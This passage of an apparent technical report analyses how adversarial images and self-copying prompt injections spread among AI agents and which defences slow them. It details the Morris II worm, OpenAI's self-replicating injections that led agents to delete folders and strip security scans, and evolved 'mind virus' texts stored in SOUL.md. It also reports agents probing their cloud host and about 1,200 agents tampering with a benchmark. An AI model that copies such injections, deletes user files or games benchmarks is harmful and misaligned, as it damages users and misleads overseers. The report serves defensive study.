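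Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, ran separate populations of 128 agents on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, each with four initial carriers. By round 24, every agent in every population had been infected at least once. The round-by-round equation predicts that a perfect image would leave 51% of agents infected after eight rounds, and Ma and colleagues measured 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and 41% for Qwen2-VL. Their results for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to the last digit, which is hard to explain except as a copying error, so the real results for one of these models are probably missing.

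The attack therefore works on at least one model that the original study didn't include. But the models in these replications date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The newer transfer attacks described earlier make current commercial models misdescribe images, but that doesn't show that those models would retrieve an image for every plan or repeat a chosen sentence word for word.

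All the repeats also kept the original chat system, in which agents send an image in every chat and store every image they receive. *MIP against Agent* (2025) uses adversarial image patches to hijack a different kind of agent, one that operates a computer by looking at the screen, and warns that such attacks could replicate across connected systems. If a hijacked agent posted the patch where other agents would see it, the patch could spread even if agents didn't store it in an album.

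### Networks and hubs

In *Agent Smith*, any agent can meet any other, but real agents usually deal with the same few partners. A network can be written as a matrix $A$, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if agents $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Let β now be the chance per round that a carrier passes the image along a given link, and let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ is a carrier. While carriers are rare,

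$$x_{t+1} = \big[(1-\gamma)I + \beta A\big]\,x_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeatedly multiplying by a matrix makes the result grow if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which it stretches its most strongly growing pattern, is greater than 1. Here that eigenvalue is $1 - \gamma + \beta\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, so the image can spread if

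$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma} > \frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits this threshold to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues on epidemics in real networks. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends it to many other models of infection, including ones with temporary immunity. In each model, the network's shape affects the threshold only through $\lambda_1$, and the type of infection determines a constant.

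Random pairing is a special case in which each agent can reach $N-1$ others but questions a given one with probability $1/(2(N-1))$ per round. Multiplying this probability by $N-1$, the eigenvalue of a fully connected network, gives $1/2$, so the threshold is again $\beta/2 > \gamma$.

If every agent has $d$ links, $\lambda_1$ equals $d$. Hubs, meaning agents with many links, raise $\lambda_1$ above the average number of links. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours and $\lambda_1$ is 2. In a team of 100 workers linked only to one coordinator, the average is also about two links, but $\lambda_1$ is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. With γ = 0.1, β must exceed 0.05 for the image to pass the threshold in the ring, but only 0.01 in the team.

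This assumes that the coordinator contacts all 100 workers every round. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that if an agent has a fixed sending budget, adding links divides the same exposure among more recipients. If the coordinator can send an image to only one randomly chosen worker per round, but all the workers still report to it, the effective eigenvalue falls from 10 to 1 and the required β rises to 0.1.

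For large networks without an obvious centre, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses a simpler approximation:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta\,(1 + CV^2)$$

$CV$ is the standard deviation of the agents' numbers of contacts divided by the average. Suppose 90% of agents have 5 contacts and 10% have 55. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 15, so $CV$ is 1.5 and the effective infection rate is 3.25 times as high as if everyone had 10 contacts. The rate is higher because an agent with many contacts is more likely to receive the image and can pass it to more agents.

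Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows this for infections that each member of the network can catch only once. On a ring, such an infection can move only left or right and soon stops, so on average it reaches a small, fixed number of members, however large the ring is. A carrier in a chain of agents may also have no new agents to infect.

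Experiments with language-model agents also suggest that hubs matter, although none of them used images. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had agreed on one of two words, using behaviour extracted from four language models. They then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share they had to replace to switch the whole population was 3% if they replaced the hubs, 16% if they chose agents at random, and 35% if they chose those with the fewest links. Agents in this game change their word only after several exchanges, whereas an image can spread in a single chat, so these percentages don't apply to images.

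*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied malicious text that agents share in their work. Agents whose work had more readers were infected earlier in 11 of 12 runs. But among active agents, the less connected ones were eventually infected almost as often as the well-connected ones (92% versus 93%).

### From rounds to hours

In these equations, each agent has one chat per round. The table converts the round-by-round results for a million agents into clock time, assuming one initial carrier, random partners and an image in every chat.

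| Each agent chats once every | β = 1, γ = 0 (34 rounds) | β = 0.6, γ = 0.1 (79 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Minute | 34 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Hour | 1.4 days | 3.3 days |
| Day | 34 days | 79 days |

How often the agents chat affects the speed of spread far more than the number of agents or the quality of the image. A person who checks the system once a day would be too late in the first two rows but would have plenty of time in the last.

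Most agents don't send a picture in every message. If only one chat in ten includes an image, β falls to a tenth of its value. If agents lose the adversarial image only when newer images replace it, γ also falls to a tenth. The threshold then stays the same, but the spread takes about ten times as long. With a chat every minute, a perfect image would take almost five hours to reach half of the million agents.

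Computing power also limits the speed. The million-agent simulation took eight A100 graphics processors nearly a month to complete 32 rounds, or almost a day per round. Each chat used a little over one second of one processor's time, so running a round's half a million chats in one minute would take about 10,000 such processors. This limit would affect a company running all its agents on a small cluster, but not a million agents running on their own phones or servers.

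Smaller groups of agents already exchange enough messages for such an infection. Passaro and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while tampering with a benchmark. With random pairing, a perfect image would reach half of 1,200 agents in 17 rounds, or about 10,000 chats. The incident involved no adversarial image, and many of the messages may have had no reader or more than one.

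Converting rounds to hours is harder if agents lose the image after a certain amount of time rather than a certain number of chats. If each agent's memory is erased once a day on average and agents chat every hour, γ is about 1/24 per round, and the image spreads if β is above 1/12. If they chat only once a day, even a perfect image dies out, because a carrier passes it on every two days on average but loses it after one.

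## Can malicious text copy itself between agents?

The chat software in *Agent Smith* sent a picture in every chat and saved every picture that arrived, so the adversarial image could spread without getting any agent to copy it. Most working agents exchange text far more often than pictures, in emails, shared files, chat messages and code comments, and they write much of that text themselves. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent copy malicious text into what it writes.

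Malicious text can start to spread when an agent reads text that an attacker has planted, for example in an email. If the agent follows the text, it does what the attacker wants and also writes the text, or something with the same effect, where another agent will read it. If the second agent follows it too, the text has made one hop. A single hop is weak evidence of spread because researchers usually prepare the first agent themselves. A second hop requires an agent that received the text from another agent to pass on a copy that still works.

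Some malware uses a language model to break into computers. The worms described in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), for example, carry their own model with them. Such malware is a separate threat from self-copying text, because it has to install a program on every machine it reaches.

### Copying by the software and copying by the agent

In some systems, the software around the model copies the text. An email assistant may save every incoming message and look up old ones when it writes a new one, so planted text enters its memory however the model responds to it. In other systems, the text spreads only if the agent itself writes it down.

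Software copies text exactly, but an agent that repeats an idea in its own words may lose part of it. If each agent has a 90% chance of keeping the instruction to pass the text on, the instruction has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewritings.

Morris II, the email worm mentioned at the start of this report, uses both kinds of copying. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) aimed it at assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a store of past emails and add the relevant ones to the model's input. The attacker's email enters the store like any other. When a later search retrieves it, the model puts private data and a copy of the attacker's text into the email it is writing, and the recipient's assistant automatically stores that email. The model still has to repeat the text for the worm to spread.

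Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on a group of email assistants, where it was meant to steal data from one assistant after another, and studied how factors such as the amount of context affected its success. Another version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* also covers spam, attacks hidden in images, and attackers with and without access to the model's parameters. The models tested were ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. These were early 2024 versions, so the results show that the design can work but provide little evidence about current assistants.

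Adversarial strings can also copy themselves by making a model repeat them as soon as it reads them (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Mind Viruses*). These strings spread well, but they leave the agent unable to do anything else, so they are poorly suited to an attacker who wants the agent to act. *Mind Viruses* also cites two experiments on spread between agents. In one, by Weckbecker's group, an infected agent shifted the dispositions of the agents it talked to without either side noticing. In the other, by Peigne-Lefebvre's group, malicious instructions spread between collaborating agents that had very few tools.

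### What OpenAI found in training

An agent can copy text without any special memory system, and OpenAI has found its own models doing so. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports on a company post of 25 September 2026 that described prompt injections that make an agent reproduce them in its output. OpenAI found them in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the attacker had to achieve something harmful, as in ordinary training with GPT-Red, and also make the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

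In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions about which language to reply in and to quote the whole message, with a technical-sounding reason for the quoting. The agent follows both instructions, so its reply contains the injection.

Other examples did more damage. A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A fake note about an earlier session led another agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how a program is put together. In a test on the workplace chat service Slack, a series of messages drew an agent away from its user's task, and it sent messages the attacker wanted and reposted the injection. CBINEWS calls this attack "multi-hop", but the hops are messages that one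 agent read in sequence.

OpenAI demonstrated the copying step, but none of these examples includes another agent reading the copy, so they don't show text spreading between agents. OpenAI also simulated every tool call, so no real email or file was involved. The attacking and target models were both based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file examples, and both were GPT-5.5 in the Slack example, so the tests don't show that a copy would work on another company's model.

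The email example has another gap, because a reply normally goes back to the sender, who is the attacker. The injection would reach someone new only if other people were on the thread or if the agent also copied it into other emails. That is easy to imagine in an office where long threads have a dozen recipients, but it means the number of readers per copy matters as much as whether the agent follows the injected instructions.

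OpenAI has since made self-copying one of the goals it gives GPT-Red, so that future models encounter such injections during training. Antipov (2026) adds in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* that the company runs its experiments with attacking models in its most heavily protected research clusters.

### Six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested what happens after the copying step. They call an idea or goal a mind virus if agents that adopt it act in ways that spread it. All four authors hold fellowships or jobs at Anthropic, which made some of the models they tested, but they have published their code.

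One of their two experiments used a team of six coding agents that each ran for 30 turns. The agents took subtasks from a shared queue and worked in the same file system. They could run commands, send one another private messages, and write to a memory file. The researchers infected one agent by replacing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, with a text that gave it an ideology and a drive to spread it. They left that agent with only the messaging tool, so the ideology could at first spread only through messages.

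The researchers tried four ideologies. Two were mostly benign: devotion to whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were harmful. One called for a single country to dominate the world (China, the United States or Germany, depending on the version), and the other called for AI systems to dominate people.

Nobody knows in advance which wording will spread, so the researchers used an evolutionary search. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote variations on a pool of system prompts, the researchers ran each one in a team of agents and scored how far it spread, and Kimi used the scores to write the next generation. Like Hofer's adaptive attacker, this search requires repeated trials but no gradients or parameters.

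The researchers used each agent's memory file to decide whether it was infected. Near the end of each run, the software sent every agent a notice that its context was about to be erased and gave it one last turn to write down anything to be kept. Another language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the ideology, counted as an infection. The researchers had also tried judging the whole record of the run and asking the agents questions afterwards, but found those measures noisy.

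The memory file is a sensible measure because a restarted agent would work from it, but this measure can miss infections. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on AI welfare because it didn't write to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of ability. A high score doesn't show that the agent did any harm.

The benign ideologies spread in both models the researchers compared most closely, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the harmful ones generally worked only on Gemini. In a wider comparison, AI supremacy infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

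### Did the ideas spread beyond the first agent's contacts?

In the layout described so far, the first infected agent could message all five of the others, and it did much of the persuading itself. The whole team might therefore become infected without any of those five infecting another agent.

The researchers also tried a layout in which the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach everyone else. Adoption was low because the ideas usually stopped with that colleague, though in some runs the colleague infected the others. The researchers had bred these texts in the open layout, where an agent gains nothing from making its listeners good spreaders. The low adoption may therefore be due as much to how the texts were bred as to the agents themselves, much as an adversarial image optimised on one model can fail on another.

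Infected agents behaved differently depending on the ideology. A team of Haiku agents devoted to whales wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine researchers, but couldn't because it had no email. In one Gemini run with an AI supremacy ideology, the agents dropped their tasks, probed the cloud service they were running on, and wrote scripts to keep the ideology in place. This was the only one of 20 runs that included such a probe. Agents more often made files meant to help the ideology persist or spread, and they commonly discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not adopted it.

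### Ten hops with a memory wipe in between

To spread through a large network, an idea has to survive many hops, and agents on the internet may meet only briefly. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore paired agents for one short session at a time in their other experiment, which they call the virus chain. Each agent had its own file system, and the software erased its conversation after the session, so it could remember only what was in its files.

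The most important of those files was SOUL.md, which holds the agent's current character and goals. The setup copies this file's role from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The software inserts SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can edit it. If an agent accepts an idea and writes it there, it will read that idea as its own instructions in the next session.

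The number of infected agents in a chain soon grows too large to simulate, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings per hop, divided among the agents infected in the previous hop. They estimated the infection rate at each hop as the share of its meetings that led to a new infection.

Many ideologies from the coding teams kept spreading but lost their content, because each agent reworded the idea and blended it with the helpful character in its default SOUL.md. After several hops, one text about American dominance had become a note that the agents depended on ordinary Linux computers. The infection rate did not fall as the ideology faded. Selection explains this well enough, since a version that agents accept more easily can spread at least as well as the original.

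The researchers then evolved new texts, scoring each on whether the ideology survived a chain of two hops. Some of these texts stayed mostly intact over ten hops. These tended to ask the agent to copy at least part of the text exactly, which makes copying by an agent more like copying by software. Many others that had done well over two hops lost their content over longer chains.

### Texts that carry an action

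An attacker is more likely to want an agent to take a particular action than to hold a particular belief. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved texts to make agents take four actions, which ranged from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting files from the user's home directory or running an installation script from an unknown source. The texts for all four actions spread in chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and in chains of Gemini 3 Flash agents. The average infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant.

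The table breaks down the meetings by where the infected agent had stored the text. The seed agent is the one the researchers infected.

| Infected agent | Infects the other agent | Fails to pass the text on | Other agent doesn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Text in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Text only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents with the text only in files other than SOUL.md infected far fewer partners, mainly because they ignored or overlooked the text when they woke up. When they did pass it on, the attempt succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 71% for agents that had the text in SOUL.md. Infections therefore persist mainly through SOUL.md, which is included in the system prompt.

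About 88% of infected agents had the text in SOUL.md, so the overall infection rate per meeting was about 50%. The text spreads exponentially only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, as with the cascades described earlier. At this rate, that takes more than two meetings with clean agents. With one meeting each, the text would survive ten hops in about one in a thousand chains. The steady rates in the experiment don't reflect this loss because the researchers always continued from agents already infected.

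These rates are also for the best texts found in a long search. The breeding program never found a working version of the file deletion text, so the researchers had to use Claude Code, a coding agent, to refine one step by step. A text meant to steal secrets never worked on Haiku, though it sometimes worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

### Harmful content and the excuse that comes with it

Although harmful content spread less well overall, an instruction to delete a user's files did spread among Haiku agents in the virus chain, while no harmful ideology did. The text presented the deletion as tidying a shared machine after its previous user. Such a disguise is harder to apply to a political manifesto because its aims are explicit. The agents seem to have judged the stated purpose more than the effect, which fits Hofer's observation that successful injections against GPT-5 looked like a normal step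 in the user's task.

Some agents accepted the text and passed it on but read the installation script before running it, so the script ran less often than the text spread.

The evolved texts also share themes of consciousness, survival across memory wipes, resonance and echoes, often in the tone of science fiction, whether their subject is whales or national supremacy. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that language models associate these themes with ideas that spread. Since a language model wrote all the variations, the shared style may also partly reflect how that model tends to write. A filter for such language would catch many of these texts but would probably miss OpenAI's trainer email, which reads like a routine office request.

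### Which models and situations resisted

The action texts were bred on Haiku, so their success on other models is transfer. They usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, although it comes from the same company as Haiku. Even the Sonnet seed agent, which had the text in its own SOUL.md, refused it, deleted it and warned its partner. Breeding texts directly against Sonnet also failed, even for benign actions.

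This differs from Hofer's result, where strings made on a small Qwen model worked on other Qwen models but rarely on other companies' models. Those strings contained machine-optimised tokens, while the mind viruses are plain-language arguments, which any model can follow and some have learned to reject. A model's ability alone doesn't explain whether it resists. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team but accepted the action texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly until the researchers gave it an empty SOUL.md.

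Agents without a task or a defined character were infected most easily. Giving an agent a coding task lowered the infection rate, mainly because infected agents worked on their project files and did not pass the text on. A vivid personality did not protect agents. One playing a pirate installed the software, saved the text and reported back in character. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them noticeably more suspicious of what they read.

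A short warning worked far better than any of these. The researchers added a paragraph to the default SOUL.md that described mind viruses as "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". In the virus chain, agents with this paragraph became almost completely immune, and texts bred to get past it failed. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the text.

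Such cures could protect agents that never received the warning. Suppose that an infected agent infects half of the unwarned agents it meets, and that a warned agent cures half of the infected agents it meets. If agents meet at random and nothing else changes, the infection shrinks once more than half of the population has the warning. (The cure rate here is invented for the example.)

The warning closely describes this kind of attack, though. Every text in the chain openly asked the agent to adopt something and recruit others. An agent on guard against ideologies might well comply with an injection that only asks it to include the previous email below its reply, because that request doesn't look like a pattern of thought.

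### How complete is each demonstration?

To spread on its own, a malicious text would have to enter a system from outside, make more than one hop between agents, and work on whatever models it reaches, all without a person steering it. The experiments cover different parts of these requirements.

| Case | Second hop | Models | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Part of the attack, which steals data from a chain of assistants | ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA | The attacker sent an email, and recipients did not have to click |
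| OpenAI's injections | None shown | One target model per example | Users gave the agent ordinary tasks |
| Mind virus, coding team | In some runs | One model per team | Researchers rewrote one agent's system prompt |
| Mind virus, chain | Yes, up to ten hops | One model per chain | Researchers rewrote one agent's SOUL.md |

OpenAI's examples and the virus chain test different stages of spread. In OpenAI's tests, the text arrived from outside, in content the agent read for its user, but nobody passed the copy to another agent. The virus chain had many hops, but the researchers infected the first agent by hand, so that agent's 61% success rate is not the chance that a stranger's message would start an outbreak.

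Populations of agents running on different models remain the biggest gap. If half of the agents that an infected agent meets run on an immune model such as Sonnet 4.6, the infection rate per meeting falls from about 50% to 25%, and each infected agent has to meet more than four others, instead of more than two, for the infection to keep spreading. Spread could fall further if the immune agents also cure their partners, as warned agents often did. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to have more trouble keeping their content when agents and their interactions vary.

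None of the cases required a person to approve the copying. In OpenAI's email example, a user started the task and could have noticed a long quotation at the bottom of the draft by reading it. Many people would ignore it, since email programs routinely add such quotations.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak, is the closest thing to a natural test. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation and tried to breed texts that would spread through posts instead of private messages. The methods that had worked in the virus chain failed. The agents trusted posts less than private messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. Agents that did adopt the idea reposted it in such a diluted form that no others adopted it from them.

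The researchers got moderate spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents only when they had software do the copying. They changed the installation script to replace the agent's SOUL.md with an infected one. The post then had to get an agent to run one script, and the agent no longer had to write out the text or keep it without the script's help.

On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea but no sign that any had spread very successfully. This offers some reassurance about the plain-language texts people have tried so far on a network where every message is a post from a stranger, but less about agents inside a company, which routinely read one another's files and emails.

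## What reduces transfer and stops spread?

A self-copying input spreads only if it fools the agents it reaches and they pass it on faster than they lose it. Defenders can make a single model harder to fool, make examples crafted on one model less likely to fool another, lower the infection rate β, or raise the recovery rate γ. Cascades require other measures because they spread a false output rather than the adversarial example itself.

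### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on altered inputs. The developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the worst change the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training images, a program runs projected gradient descent against the current model to approximate the allowed changes that raise the loss most. The developer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The program has to craft new examples throughout training because the worst changes depend on the model's current parameters.

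Adversarial training takes less computation when the examples are crafted with the fast gradient sign method, but it can distort the model's loss near each training image so that the gradient no longer points toward a damaging change. A single-step attack on that model then fails, while examples crafted on another model still fool it. Ensemble adversarial training, which a group led by Florian Tramèr proposed in 2018, crafts some of the training examples on other models whose parameters are fixed. Distorting the trained model's own gradient doesn't weaken those examples, so the model has to learn to resist them.

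Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, go further and train only on examples from public models. They assume an attacker who downloads a public model and uses a known attack method, but can't train a model or send the target many queries. If $x_i$ is the image altered by combination $i$ of source model and attack method, the developer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[J(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J(f_\theta(x_i), y)\Big]$$

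where $\pi_i$ is the weight on that combination. Picking one combination at random in each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate.

A few source models are enough. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by how they were trained: normal training, training for robustness to noise and blur, and adversarial training with each of two kinds of budget. They used one model from each group for CIFAR-10, but only three models for ImageNet, where models in the fourth group were hard to find. Using all 24 public models instead raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one point.

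The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and under the most successful of 264 attacks, which combined 24 public source models with 11 methods.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

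Ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet. Few companies would accept an image classifier that gets an extra one in six ordinary photographs wrong to guard against attacks they may never see. PubDef lowers accuracy by less than two points. It is also faster to train, because a program can generate all the adversarial examples beforehand. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long with PubDef as with adversarial training.

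PubDef does not protect against attackers outside its assumptions. An attacker who obtains the parameters can reduce its accuracy to zero. Sending 1,000 queries per image reduces it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding a little random noise to each input raises PubDef's accuracy under this query attack to 75.6%, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by 3.5 points. The noise does not stop an attacker from using the target's labels to train a private substitute, as Papernot's group did with a few thousand queries. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that such a substitute might defeat their defence. PubDef therefore depends on developers keeping the parameters secret and watching for suspicious queries.

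Publishing an adversarially trained model has a cost for everyone else too, since such models make stronger sources for attacks.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

A second approach is to leave each model in an ensemble somewhat vulnerable but try to make the vulnerabilities differ, so that an example crafted on one model fails on the others.

DVERGE (2020) builds on the idea that adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same fragile features. Take a photograph of a dog, $x_s$, and one of a cat, $x$. A program alters the dog within the budget until an internal layer $h_i$ of model $i$ responds as it does to the cat:

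$$x'_i = \arg\min_{z} \lVert h_i(z) - h_i(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \lVert z - x_s \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The altered picture still looks like a dog but contains the fragile cat features that model $i$ uses. The developer then trains all the other models to label it "dog", so they learn to ignore those features. The program repeats this with each model in turn.

TRS (2021) works on gradients. For two models $F$ and $G$, the developer adds two penalties to the usual loss:

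$$\lambda_a \,\big|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\big(\lVert\nabla \ell_F(x+\delta)\rVert + \lVert\nabla \ell_G(x+\delta)\rVert\big)$$

These are almost exactly the two factors in the earlier formula for transfer, the angle between the gradients and the size of the target's gradient. The first penalty pushes the gradients towards a right angle. In the linear example, an attack on one model would then not change the other's score. In a deep network, gradients at right angles on the original image could still align on a slightly changed image, so TRS also needs the second penalty to keep the loss smooth across the whole perturbation budget.

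Neither method of making an ensemble more diverse did well when Sitawarin and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and ran their 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the DVERGE ensemble got 59.6% right under attack and the TRS ensemble 66.7%, both below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, TRS beat the single model by six points under attack (39.1% versus 32.8%) but was five points worse on ordinary images. DVERGE, which was designed for CIFAR-10, barely trained on CIFAR-100 and got only 6.3% right on ordinary images. A competitor ran these tests, and the attacks came from outside models, so the results don't show how well each ensemble reduced transfer among its own members. But a company would face attacks from outside models.

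There may be a limit to how different accurate models can be. If a feature helps to tell cats from dogs, preventing one model from using it because another already does makes the first model somewhat less accurate.

### Does buying from different vendors help?

People who build systems of agents often hope to get this diversity without extra work by mixing models from several companies. There is some evidence that this helps against text attacks, since token strings crafted on a small Qwen model rarely worked on other companies' models. The evidence is much weaker for image attacks, since images crafted on public encoders usually fool commercial models.

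PubDef's results count against the claim as well. Sitawarin and colleagues chose their 24 public models to be as varied as possible and tried to avoid taking two with the same architecture or from the same paper. Yet a model that had trained on examples from four of them, made with a single attack method, lost only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 when they tested it on all the other combinations. They infer that the 264 attacks are much more alike than researchers had expected. The way a source model had been trained also mattered more than its architecture. When they left out the source that was robust to noise and blur, accuracy under attack fell by 31.7 points. (These models did all learn the same task from public data, which commercial models from different companies may not.)

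A model's vendor is also a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer to it. The texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved on Claude Haiku worked on models from Google and OpenAI but not on Claude Sonnet.

Even real diversity may leave a population above the threshold. Suppose three vendors each supply a third of the agents, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. An adversarial image that works on only one vendor's agents dies out, because spread then requires more than a third of the agents to be vulnerable. If the image has an independent 30% chance of also working on each of the other vendors' agents, it works on at least one of them

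$$1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$$

of the time, and then it spreads. If all three vendors use the same public encoder to retrieve images, mixing them probably achieves nothing.

I would test a specific pair of models against transferred attacks before relying on their differences.

### Lowering the infection rate

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's and user's messages above text returned by tools, such as the email. The software labels each piece of text with its source, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

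The labels don't help if the model goes by what a text looks like. One attack that GPT-Red found imitates the target's private reasoning inside a search result, and the target then continues as if the attacker's step were its own. In one test reported by Wallace and colleagues, teaching the hierarchy was not enough without training against strong attacks. GPT-5.1, which had learned the hierarchy but had not trained against GPT-Red, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained against GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

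GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the set that people had written for Dziemian's competition, apart from one that the software had scored wrongly. These were old attacks, replayed unchanged. Wallace and colleagues warn that models can overfit to a fixed set of attacks and stay vulnerable to people who adapt their attacks, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. Separation also causes problems in ordinary use, because some documents contain instructions that the user wants followed, such as the installation steps for a program.

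Defenses can also check messages passing between agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes several designs. GUARDIAN treats the agents' exchanges as a graph that changes over time and flags suspicious patterns, Safeguard blocks information leaks during conversations and tool calls, and BlockA2A gives each agent an identity that others can verify and revoke. Identity checks stop impostors but not infected agents, because those agents still have valid identities.

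A checker that blocks a share $d$ of infected messages lowers β to $(1-d)\beta$. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, it has to block two thirds to reach the threshold. Wu and colleagues tested a language model as an inspector of agents' replies. Judging each reply once, it classified 84.7% of them correctly, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the replies. If half the replies were malicious, the inspector missed a quarter of those and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. That would lower β to 0.15, below the threshold. But if a person spent a minute on each false alarm, 10,000 harmless messages would create more than nine hours of work.

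Running the inspector three times and counting any alarm as a detection cut misses from 12.5% to 3.0% but raised false alarms from 2.8% to 7.9%. The calculation also assumes the inspector checks each copy independently. Copies of one text are nearly identical, so an attacker who finds a wording that passes once can expect it to keep passing.

Limiting what agents may write to memory doesn't depend on recognising the attack. In the virus chain, infections persisted mainly through SOUL.md. If that file had been read-only, an infected agent would have infected about 17% of its partners and needed about six meetings instead of two to keep the text spreading. These estimates assume that nobody bred new texts for the changed conditions. The agents also could no longer have revised their own goals and habits, which is the file's purpose.

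Controls like these tend to make agents worse at working together, a trade-off that the survey calls the "multi-agent security tax". For example, giving agents false memories of safely handling a malicious message reduces the spread of malicious instructions, as do general safety instructions, but both tend to make the agents cooperate less. The short warning that worked so well in the virus chain takes almost no effort to add, though it covers only one kind of attack.

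### Two modest defences together

Partial defences can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. *Agent Smith* shows that the adversarial image dies out whenever the infection rate β is at most twice the recovery rate γ. Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. If a message check halves β to 0.3 and faster memory expiry raises γ to 0.15, β equals 2γ and the image dies out. With only one of these defences, β would still be above 2γ.

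| Defence | β | γ | Long-run share of carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.10 | 67% |
| Message check | 0.3 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Memory expiry | 0.6 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0% |

A defense that exactly meets the threshold eliminates carriers slowly. The spread equation becomes $dc/dt = -0.15c^2$, so the decline slows as carriers become rare. Starting from 67%, the share takes about 660 rounds to fall to 1%, compared with about 63 if γ is 0.2. Meeting the threshold exactly also leaves no margin if an attacker improves the image slightly.

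### Forgetting and restoring

Expiring memory raises γ because an agent that deletes old content also deletes the adversarial image. Expiry alone stops the spread only if it is fast. With β = 0.6, γ must reach 0.3, so an agent could keep an image for only about three rounds on average, or two if the image were perfect (β = 1). An assistant that forgot everything after three conversations would not be very useful. Agents also keep receiving new copies during an outbreak, as the tests with albums of two suggest.

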